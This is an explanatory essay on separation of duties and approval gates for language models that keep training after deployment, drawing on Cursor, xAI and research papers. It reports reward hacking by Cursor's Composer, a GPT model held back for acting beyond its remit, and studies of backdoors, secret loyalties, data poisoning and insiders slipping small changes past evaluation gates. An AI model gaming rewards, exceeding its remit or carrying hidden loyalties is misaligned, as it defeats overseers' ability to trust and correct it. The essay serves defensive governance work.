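# Separation of duties for language models that keep training after deployment

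## What the handoff from training to deployment does, and what continued training changes

Separation of duties is an internal control that prevents any one person or team from both making a change and approving it. Accountants apply it to payments, and software companies apply it to code. Developers of large language models have had an obvious place to apply it, when the people who train a model hand a finished version to the people who deploy it. A check at this handoff works as long as the model stays the same afterward. Some companies now keep training a model on customers' data while those customers use it, so any check on these later changes has to happen somewhere else.

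### Weights, training and deployment

A language model is a very large network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences the other. The weights start out random, as the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone who can change them can change its behaviour.

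Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which gives it most of its general knowledge. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further so that the model follows instructions, declines dangerous requests and does particular jobs well. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a scoring program assigns the attempt a reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make higher-reward behavior more likely. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model through continued pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor started from the published weights of another model, Kimi 2.5, and used the same process for Composer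 2.5, as deeplearning.ai reports in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

During training, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Deploying a model means loading one checkpoint onto servers and letting people use it. The servers read the weights to answer a question but don't change them, so praising a chatbot for a good answer has no effect on its weights.

### The four duties

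Auditors usually divide a transaction into four duties: authorising it, executing it, keeping custody of the assets, and reviewing the records. In a government office that buys supplies with a purchase card, one employee places the order, another authorises the payment, a third certifies that the funds exist, and a fourth reviews the transactions afterwards. *2-10. Separation of Duties*, a section of the US government's purchase-card rules, says the purpose is to catch innocent mistakes as well as fraud. *Segregation of Duties*, a guide by Nicholls State University's internal auditors, adds that the person who holds the assets should not also keep the records of them. Otherwise, that person could take a laptop from the storeroom and delete its entry from the inventory.

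The four duties carry over to a model. The training team executes the change, and a person or body outside that team, the release authority, authorises it. The engineers who run the checkpoint store and the servers have custody of the model, and evaluators and auditors do the review. Software companies already separate duties in a similar way. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing risk in software supply chains, gives the example of barring contracted developers from moving their own code into production. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* assigns development, testing and system administration to different people.

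The usual reference for information systems is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to set access permissions on its systems to support the separation. NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, so a company could formally comply with a list that omits retraining. Separation is meant to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", but two people who conspire can still get a bad change through. NIST also says that the people who administer access controls should not administer audit functions, and it warns that violations can span several systems. For example, an engineer with no permission to deploy a model may still be able to edit the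 code that computes its rewards.

A related control, AC-3(2), covers dual authorisation, or two-person control, under which a privileged command runs only after two authorised people approve it. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where safety needs an immediate response. Dual authorisation differs from separation of duties, which gives different acts to different people, but a release process can use both.

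One danger is unnoticed error, where an update makes the model worse in some respect that its makers did not think to check. The other is deliberate tampering by an insider. This could range from the "unauthorized manipulations" that xAI blamed for offensive output from its Grok 3 chatbot (Béchard, 2025, *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*) to a secret loyalty, which is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group.

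### Why the frozen model made a good control point

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) lists four steps in the usual life of a model: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. To freeze a model, the trainers stop training, choose one checkpoint and leave its weights unchanged. Both later steps depend on freezing, because evaluators, whether inside the company or at a government institute, test that checkpoint and the company then ships the same one. If users receive the model that the evaluators tested, the evaluators' report stays valid until the next release.

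The two sides can verify that they have the same M by comparing hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Evaluators can therefore include the hash in their approval, and the deployment team can recompute it from the file it received. A match shows that the file is the one the evaluators tested, but not that the tests were good.

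A frozen file also marked the handoff between the people who trained a model and the people who ran it. Google Cloud's machine learning guidance treats the training system and the serving system as distinct production systems that need different quality practices. *Automating the ML process*, course notes by eavelardev, summarises Google's maturity scale, which runs from manual work to full automation. At the lowest level, researchers build models by hand and have little connection with the operations teams. At the highest, software integrates training, validation and deployment. Engineers see the gap between the teams as a source of delay and mistakes, with good reason, but it also served as a partial control, because a model could not reach users until a second group had received it. The gap was already narrowing before chatbots. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, which covers automated continuous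 training, applies mainly to predictive systems.

When a model keeps learning in use, its weights are no longer frozen before deployment. The Oxford group describes the new sequence as train, evaluate, deploy, and then a continuing loop of deployment, update and drift. Evaluators examined the original model, M, but users receive updated versions, M′ and then M″. The group illustrates this with a thought experiment about CodeBot, a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from live use. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If updates reward whatever satisfies users, CodeBot gradually becomes less likely to refuse, even though nobody attacked it or decided on the change. The example is not a measurement, but the mechanism is ordinary, because the weights that produce refusals are among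 those that each update adjusts.

### Five cases

How much of the handoff survives depends on what changes, how often it changes and who hears of it.

Announced releases preserve the handoff from training to deployment. The developer trains a new version, gives it a new name or number, tests it and publishes it. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. Meta's Muse Wonder and the public opening of Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon*. Developers can also cancel a release at this stage. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference because the model had failed alignment tests by continuing with tasks beyond its remit without the user's permission, Xataka reported in *Google ha presentado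 Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). OpenAI could refuse the model because it was a finished candidate that the public did not yet have. The cancellation does not show how independent the decision was of the team that trained the model, and Xataka objects that the companies make such decisions by criteria that no outsider can audit.

A silent update replaces the model behind an unchanged name without notifying users. A handoff may still take place inside the company, but customers and outside testers cannot tell. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o under the same name, then withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people. In July 2025, after Grok 3 had praised Hitler, xAI said that its millions of users let it "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", CBS News reported. No silent update of a leading model in late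 2026 has been publicly confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because companies disclose little about how often they update.

Grok 4.20, which was in public beta in February and March 2026, reportedly followed a similar practice. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of deploying, collecting feedback, learning and validating, with A/B tests (trials of two versions on different users) before each release. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, confirmed weekly upgrades. Both sources are weak, since the second is a retailer's blog and both rely on what Musk and xAI chose to announce. If they are right, users knew the timetable, so the updates were not fully silent, but one version name covered a series of different models.

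*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor serves Composer checkpoints to customers and has replaced them as often as every five hours after automatic tests. There is still formally a handoff, because each checkpoint is a fixed file that somebody could hash, test and reject. But a second team has almost no time to examine it, and automatic tests do most of the checking that people used to do. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor and had trained a new model, Grok 4.5, alongside it. The practice is therefore now in use inside a developer of general-purpose models, although no public evidence shows SpaceXAI updating Grok 4.5 several times a day.

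When weights change per user or per interaction, there is no single model to hand over. If each customer's copy learns separately, there are soon at least as many models as users, as Wilf-Townsend (2025) observed in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, and an approval of the original soon stops applying to any of them. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, makes a related point in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust", and a model that never stopped learning could behave differently for different people. No commercial frontier model is known to work this way. The nearest product comes from the start-up Trajectory, which adapts open models to each client company and periodically retrains them on failures from daily use, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). For its client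 Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants, the useful failures are conversations that the software had to pass to a human. Periodic retraining still produces checkpoints, so a handoff remains possible, but it has to be staffed for each client.

In the most common case, and the one easiest to confuse with learning, the weights stay frozen while the memory or instructions change. When Claude recalls a user's earlier conversation, it consults notes in a separate database and its weights don't change, as Transformer explains. An operator can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes. The handoff of the weights still holds in this case, but it never covered memory, instructions, filters or routing. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share one model and differ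 in the safeguards that Fable adds, according to Xataka. Claude Opus 5.5 sends cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, Last Week in AI reports. Someone who edited that routing rule would change what users receive without changing the hash of any checkpoint.

### What is on the market in late 2026, and what is still research

In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and in January 2026 the Oxford group agreed that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. In May Infobae still described most deployed systems as static. In June the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for change in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, complaining that laboratories waste the experience from deployment. He estimates that a laboratory uses 30 to 50 per cent of its computing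 to serve users, and says that this work does almost nothing to improve the model, even though only real use reveals what customers want and where the model fails them.

On public evidence, the statement holds for frontier general-purpose models whose weights change as they work. It does not hold if "learning in use" includes frequent retraining on what users did. Cursor does that with a specialised coding model, and xAI claims to have done it weekly with a general one. Other companies sell the method as a service. In January, Datawizz (2026) announced a product that turns a client's live traffic, user corrections and reopened support tickets into training data, and tests each update before rollout. Its founder, Iddo Gino, said that training and serving "have historically lived in separate worlds" and that the product bridges the gap. The old check relied on that separation. Datawizz is describing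 its own product, however, and it adds that "continuous" is a setting the client can configure.

Research has gone further than the products. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module changes its own weights in real time in response to surprising input. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a method with a scheduled "sleep" phase, which Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* summarises. During use, the model holds new information in short-term components. In the sleep phase, it stops taking input, moves that information into newly opened long-term weights, and trains on examples it has generated. Google has not put the method into a product, and the mathematics tests used an open model with 8 billion weights. Search Engine Journal expects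 that, if the method ships, the knowledge inside Google's models would change on a cycle that nobody outside the company could see. The schedule is useful for designing controls, because a team could test the model after each sleep phase before switching it back on.

In a preprint of 16 November 2026 from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other US universities, a language model edited its own weights without a human trainer. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights received those weights, graded practice problems in mathematics and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. It could then submit an edit or withdraw it. Eight reported sessions under one protocol produced three submissions, the best of which raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Three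 smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

Earlier that month a group at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. An approver who accepted the update because it changed so few weights would have missed a sixfold rise in the score.

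## Mapping the update loop and who can change the model in it

An approver also needs to know how an update came about. When a model trains on live use, many of the people who shape an update never change the weights directly. Some decide what the software records about users, some decide which of those records to use, and some write the code that turns the records into rewards. Anyone who wants to separate these duties first has to map the loop and identify who can change each part. Cursor has described its loop in enough detail to use as an example, but it has said almost nothing about who controls it.

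### From a user's reaction to a new checkpoint

Developers mostly train coding models on practice tasks in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor find it much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it, so they also train their model, Composer, on its real interactions with customers. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, described another weakness on a Sequoia Capital podcast. He said a model can behave differently in a training environment than in production, and can pick up tricks that raise its reward in the training environment.

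Each cycle begins in the client, the Cursor software on the customer's machine, which records how the customer responds to the model's work. Data pipelines carry those records to the training system, and Cursor's code converts them into rewards. One cycle uses billions of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The training software then adjusts all the weights to produce a new checkpoint. Cursor tests this checkpoint for significant regressions from the previous version, using evaluation suites that include its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint to customers who use Auto, a setting that chooses a model for them.

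If Cursor ran its five-hour cycle without a break, it would produce four or five checkpoints a day and more than thirty a week.

Cursor measured the benefit in an A/B test on Composer 1.5. Edits by the updated model stayed in the customer's code 2.28 per cent more often, customers sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response latency fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, and they don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. The gains are believable, but they concern the same user reactions that the training tries to improve. Such a test would not detect a change in behaviour that customers neither notice nor mind.

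### Why training on live data favours speed

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a great deal of data on which suggestions people accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. Cursor could assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

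0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 0.25, so training teaches Tab not to make suggestions below that point. The real reward is more complicated, since it also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

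The example also shows how much power the author of the reward has. If an engineer changed only the two numbers in the scoring program, to 0.90 and −0.10, the expected reward would become p − 0.10. The training software would then push Tab to show even suggestions that users reject almost nine times out of ten.

Speed comes into it because of how the software works out which way to move the weights. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which rests on this formula:

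∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the user's code, and a for the model's suggestion. π is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, R is the reward for it, and J is the average reward. The left side gives the direction in which to move the weights to raise J. The right side is an average that Cursor can estimate from its logs, but only if the logged suggestions came from the model it is now updating, which engineers call on-policy data. After each update, the existing logs come from an older model, so Cursor has to deploy the new one to collect fresh data. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a Tab checkpoint and gather the data for the next step, and Jain wanted to make this much faster.

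Deployment is therefore part of data collection, so a slow approval disrupts training as well as delaying the release. If a reviewer took a week over each Composer checkpoint, Cursor would have to stop training for that week or continue on data from an outdated model. Jackson and colleagues warn that outdated data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They say the training signal is already noisy and that seeing any progress takes large batches of data.

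The argument shows that delay is harmful, but neither post measures how harmful, so the method may not need a cycle nearly as short as five hours. The cycle could also slow down on its own. Users now respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour, but Cursor expects future models to work in the background for longer, with users returning only every few hours. Users would then give feedback less often, and each time they would be judging a finished piece of work.

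The urge to deploy early can also lead teams to test updates too late. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version of a Cursor-style loop for code suggestions. The software trains the model on each acceptance or rejection and sends the updated model straight back to the coding assistant to collect more feedback. The A/B test that determines whether the new model goes into production comes only after this online training. By then, the people who supply the feedback have been using updated weights for some time without anyone having approved them.

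### Two flaws in Composer's reward

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed the flaw by keeping these examples and scoring them as failures. It hasn't disclosed how it found the problem.

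In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on its edits. Composer could lose reward for a poor edit but not for a clarifying question, so it learned to ask questions when an edit looked risky. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too often, and without a correction the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor found the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

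Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, because real customers want their work done and react when it isn't. In their view, each hack amounts to a bug report. That is a fair point about failures that annoy people, but an extra polite question may not annoy anyone, and monitoring exposed that pattern. The researchers don't credit the evaluation suites with either discovery.

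The first flaw was in a data filter and the second was in the reward code. Each changed what customers received, although nobody had edited a weight by hand or intended the result. Someone could have made the same changes deliberately, and colleagues would have had trouble telling them from honest mistakes.

### Who holds which power

The table lists seven parts of the loop that somebody can change, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The second column contains what Cursor and its partners have disclosed. Cursor has not named the teams or approvers responsible, so the third column is a guess based on how software companies usually divide such work. The last column is a recommendation.

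| Power over | Disclosed | Likely holder (inferred) | The same team should not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Client software turns user reactions into training signals | Product engineers | Deployment path |
| Data filters | Cursor once discarded broken tool calls and now keeps them | Data engineers or model trainers | Evaluation suite |
| Reward code | Part of the reward depends on edits; Cursor changed it after a reward hack | Model trainers | Evaluation suite |
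| Training settings, including the starting checkpoint | Large batches; Kimi K2.5 as the starting point; an outside company's training platform | Model trainers, with the outside company's engineers | Deployment path |
| Evaluation suite | CursorBench and other tests look for significant regressions | Model trainers | Reward code, data filters |
| Deployment path | Cursor deploys candidates with good results | Infrastructure engineers | Logging, training settings, system prompt |
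| System prompt | Nothing in Cursor's account of the loop | Product engineers | Deployment path |

The reward code and the evaluation suite are the most important pair to keep apart. An engineer who controlled both could reward a behaviour and remove the test that would reveal it. An engineer who controlled the data filters and the evaluation suite could do much the same by dropping every example in which users objected to a behaviour, along with the matching test. Good test results let a Composer candidate through to customers, so whoever writes the tests largely decides what passes. Cursor's researchers presented CursorBench in the same technical report as Composer 2's training, which suggests that one group worked on both, although it doesn't prove that the same people can edit both today.

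In its announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor acknowledged that existing benchmarks don't capture communication style or calibration of effort well, and that both matter in real use. An update could therefore make either one worse and still pass tests that were run honestly.

The other pairs all involve deployment. Someone who controls both the training settings and deployment could train a private variant and serve it without submitting it to any test. Someone who can both write the system prompt and deploy it can change it without anyone else's agreement. Logging and deployment should be separate because an engineer who can swap the model should not be able to alter the records of how it behaved after the swap.

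Two teams could share the seven powers and separate every pair in the table, if one team shaped the updates and the other tested and released them. The second team would still depend on the first team's logs, so it would need a copy that the first team couldn't edit.

People outside Cursor may also have access to Composer's training system. Kimi.ai, which made Composer's starting model, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor uses the model through a hosted reinforcement learning and inference platform run by another company, Fireworks. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, the host said that Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks had spent several of the previous months "moonlighting at Cursor" to support much of the infrastructure. This is not improper, and a small developer may have no better way to get the expertise. But a list of permissions that covered only Cursor's employees could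 leave out people who can access the training system. No public document describes what Fireworks staff can change.

### The change to Grok's prompt

The two best-documented cases of unauthorised change at a chatbot company both involved a system prompt at xAI in 2025. In February, Grok briefly stopped using sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change to the prompt.

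Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone again modified the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI had a procedure for reviewing prompt changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", the company said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

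xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised a round-the-clock team to respond to problems that automated systems miss, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The second promise addresses the actual failure. A review that an employee can bypass is only a custom, and it becomes a control when the system refuses any change that lacks a second person's approval. Publication helps less, because outsiders can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

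The evidence comes almost entirely from xAI, which had an interest in blaming an individual. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they got around the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault lay in loose permissions, emergency access or a senior employee's authority.

The May change was also crude, and xAI admitted it the next day. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who said the system prompt is where someone would make a very fast change without concern for side effects. A more patient insider could change the model through training instead.

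### Slow changes and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) considers four groups of possible attackers: insiders, nation-states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. It identifies poisoned training data as their main route of attack. A security tool can flag an altered line of software, but a poisoned example changes the model's weights during training and leaves no obvious trace.

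An update loop gives an insider many chances to make small changes to the model. Suppose the evaluation suite doesn't flag a drop of less than 0.2 percentage points in the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests, because smaller changes look like noise. An insider could skew the data filter just enough to lower the refusal rate by 0.1 points per update, and every update would pass. At 33 updates a week, the rate would fall by more than three points a week. These numbers are invented, but any scheme that compares each candidate only with the previous version, as Jackson and colleagues describe, has this weakness. The insider would also have an innocent explanation for each change, since engineers adjust filters and rewards all the time.

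The most serious aim of such tampering would be to give the model a secret loyalty. The beneficiary could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that makes the model, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference. An executive may be able to give orders to both the training team and the release authority, in which case requiring approval from both would offer little protection against that executive.

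Banerjee and Aarne rank these threats by sophistication. A general political bias is fairly easy to find in ordinary evaluations. A backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is harder to find and already feasible. They judge that scheming on someone's behalf across many situations is beyond current models, but perhaps not for long.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors could detect a simple version of a secret loyalty. They built models in three sizes that favoured a particular politician under narrow conditions and otherwise behaved normally, then audited them only by conversing with them and examining their answers. When the auditors did not know whom the loyalty served, they never found it with the standard techniques, even if they knew the conditions that triggered it.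 Once they had the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 17 per cent of attempts against one model and less often against the others.

The pair also added harmless conversations to the training data, so that the poisoned ones made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of it. The loyalty persisted, appearing in 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 per cent respectively of the conversations designed to trigger it, and these differences are small enough to be chance. Outside audits did even worse on these models, detecting the loyalty in at most about 3 per cent of attempts when the auditor knew the politician's name. Because the experiment kept the amount of poisoned data roughly constant, it shows that adding a lot of ordinary data doesn't remove a loyalty. It doesn't show that a handful of bad examples could create one, and this loyalty took tens of thousands.

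Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning they were. Of the conversations with the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned in the strongest mixture, three of five in the middle one, and one of three in the weakest. These counts are too small to support a trend, and they are more informative about false alarms than about missed cases. A random hundred would contain about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations respectively, so the model probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them overall. Lamerton and Roger reply that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation, but concede that a more skilful attacker might write data that the model would not flag.

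A flag leads to an investigation only if it reaches someone who wants to investigate. An insider who runs the data filter and also reads the monitor's reports can make the flagged example disappear. A release authority that receives only the finished candidate is left with the tests that failed in this experiment. It would do better with access to the data behind each update, in records that the training team cannot alter without leaving a trace. The experiment is a limited guide to a loop like Cursor's because the models were small and open, and the loyalty was instilled in one training run rather than over hundreds of updates. The behaviour also appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those used in training.

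### Users who steer the model with their feedback

People outside the company can also influence the loop, because the model trains on their reactions. Developers have generally thought this fairly safe, since one user's votes should have little effect among millions, and many researchers believed that training on preferences affects a model's tone more than its knowledge. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *LLM Hypnosis* by simulating an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write prompts and vote on the answers but cannot write the answers or reach the training system. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to state a falsehood, then votes for the false answers.

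In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 10 per cent of a training set of 2,000 examples. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65 per cent afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen nothing wrong. In another experiment, the trained model wrote code with a security flaw in 60 per cent of open-ended programming tasks.

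The number of bad votes mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose false financial news 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the bad examples all push the model in one direction, while honest feedback on other subjects does little to counter them. If this holds for larger systems, a company can't rely on a growing customer base to protect its model.

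The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At ordinary volumes of poisoning, those answers did not contain the false facts or fake news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claim about the animal appeared in only 16 per cent of answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap. With 10 per cent of the preference data poisoned, two small models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the training pairs, but produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in only 30 and 7 per cent of new tests. The attacker in that experiment controlled the preference data directly, which an ordinary user can't do.

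Both studies used small open models, and commercial developers may have filters that would catch the attempt. Cursor relies on what people do with the code as well as what they say about it, so a false signal may take more work to send. Still, the insecure code is a worrying result for a company that sells a coding model, because the code worked well enough that an ordinary customer might accept it. The data filter is the main defence against users who send false signals, which is another reason to have someone other than its author test it.

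### Whether later updates erase tampering

The evidence partly supports the argument that frequent updates make a model safer from tampering. Each update changes the weights, so anything an insider hides in them may fade as training continues, perhaps within a few days.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took coding models that contained a backdoor and trained them further on harmless data. The training had two stages, similar to those developers use when they adapt another company's model. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated examples of good work. Before fine-tuning, the backdoor responded to its trigger in every test. Afterwards, it responded in 20 per cent of tests on a model with 7 billion weights and in 7 per cent on one with 30 billion.

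The second stage, reinforcement learning, removed almost nothing. The rate stayed at 20 per cent in the smaller model and went from 7 to 8 per cent in the larger one. When the trigger came early in a task, the larger model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a one-point change could easily be chance, and the doubling could be partly chance too. The overall pattern is a concern for a loop like Composer's, which consists of reinforcement learning.

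An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the smaller model, the rate was 74 per cent after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that simple backdoors fade over repeated updates, but that one designed to last kept more than 99 per cent of its effect. Updates therefore offer some protection against a careless attacker, but little against one who plans for them.

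The attackers in both studies tampered with the model once and then lost access to it. An insider who controls a reward or a filter keeps that access, and can restore in the next cycle whatever the last one erased. Partial erasure can help the insider, because a backdoor that responds to its trigger only 7 per cent of the time is harder to find. To learn what happened, investigators would need checkpoints from before the behaviour faded.

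## Choosing where approval gates sit

An approval gate is a point where a change must stop until a named person accepts it or it passes an authorised automatic test. When developers froze a model before release, they could do most of the checking at one gate, at the handoff, but an update loop has six places for a gate. At the early gates, people can read what they are approving but have to guess at its effects, which they can't observe until the later gates, when they have little time.

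### Gates before training

The first gate comes before the training loop runs. The training team writes a plan that states what the loop is for, which user signals it may learn from, how far the model may move from its starting point and what would make them stop. The plan should also define a change envelope, the set of inputs on which an update may change the model's behaviour. For a coding model, the envelope might allow changes to how it edits files but not to which requests it refuses. The approver has no new weights to test yet, and a sensible plan can still produce a bad model. But this is the best time to agree on what counts as failure, because nobody has a promising candidate to defend yet.

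Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, set out such a plan for Tantular Cyber, a program that scans code for security flaws and uses a small language model to explain them. An independent evaluator will set the pass marks, and the team will freeze and hash the protocol before any candidate runs. They have not run the loop yet, but an adoption rule fixed in advance proved useful in an earlier test. It led the team to reject a shorter prompt because the advice on fixing flaws got worse in 12 paired comparisons and better in none. The prompt had seemed to raise the share of explanations grounded in the scanner's evidence from 56 to 72 per cent, but the scoring left out eight of the 80 explanations because they cited nothing. Counting those eight as failures lowers the 72 per cent to 65.

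At data intake, the approver can inspect what users did before the model learns from it. This gate is awkward to staff but worth having, because reading the training data was the more successful way to find a hidden loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. A Composer cycle uses billions of tokens, and people can read only a tiny sample of them. Software has to check the rest, for example by counting the records each account supplied and holding back a batch that differs sharply from the last. Ghifiardi and Rachman plan to cap each user's feedback, filter outliers and have experts review samples. A cap would limit one persistent account, but a group could spread the same false signals over hundreds of accounts. The training team usually controls the data filter, so somebody else should set these limits and read the samples.

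The third gate applies whenever someone wants to change the reward code, the data filters or the training settings. These are the last changes that a person can read in full. If an engineer altered the two numbers in Tab's reward, for example, a reviewer could see the edit and work out what it does. The reviewer would find it harder to foresee what a model will learn to exploit. Cursor's rule of discarding invalid tool calls would probably have passed any review, since removing malformed examples is routine. The gate at least ensures that nobody makes such a change alone. The loop can keep running on the old settings during review, so a one-day review delays the improvement by only a day.

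### Gates around release

At promotion, a newly updated model (the candidate) replaces the one now serving users (the incumbent). This is the first gate where the approver has weights to run, so it is the nearest equivalent of the old handoff. Cursor's evaluation suites already act as an automatic gate at this step, but a candidate can pass with any fault they don't measure. If evaluators compare each candidate only with the incumbent, they can miss small declines that add up, so they should also compare it with the baseline, the last checkpoint that passed the full set of evaluations.

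Before a candidate replaces the incumbent for all users, the developer can send it a small share of their requests and watch the results, which engineers call a canary release. One per cent of Tab's traffic would supply about 167,000 requests an hour, enough to expose failures that no test author thought of. It would not expose faults that users overlook, such as a security hole in working code, or faults they enjoy, such as flattery. A backdoor would also stay hidden unless a user in the canary release happened to type its trigger.

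*Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) relies much more heavily on users' reactions. Costa built an assistant that rewrites its own instructions after a session. An edit goes live at once and stays only if the average user rating then rises by at least 0.05 stars and the increase is statistically significant. If the edit fails, the software repairs it once, then restores the earlier version if the repair also fails. An administrator can also veto an accepted edit during a review window. Costa tested the method in a single-operator study, on instructions that an administrator could read and delete. The method would be a poor choice for updating weights, because users receive each change before anyone has examined it.

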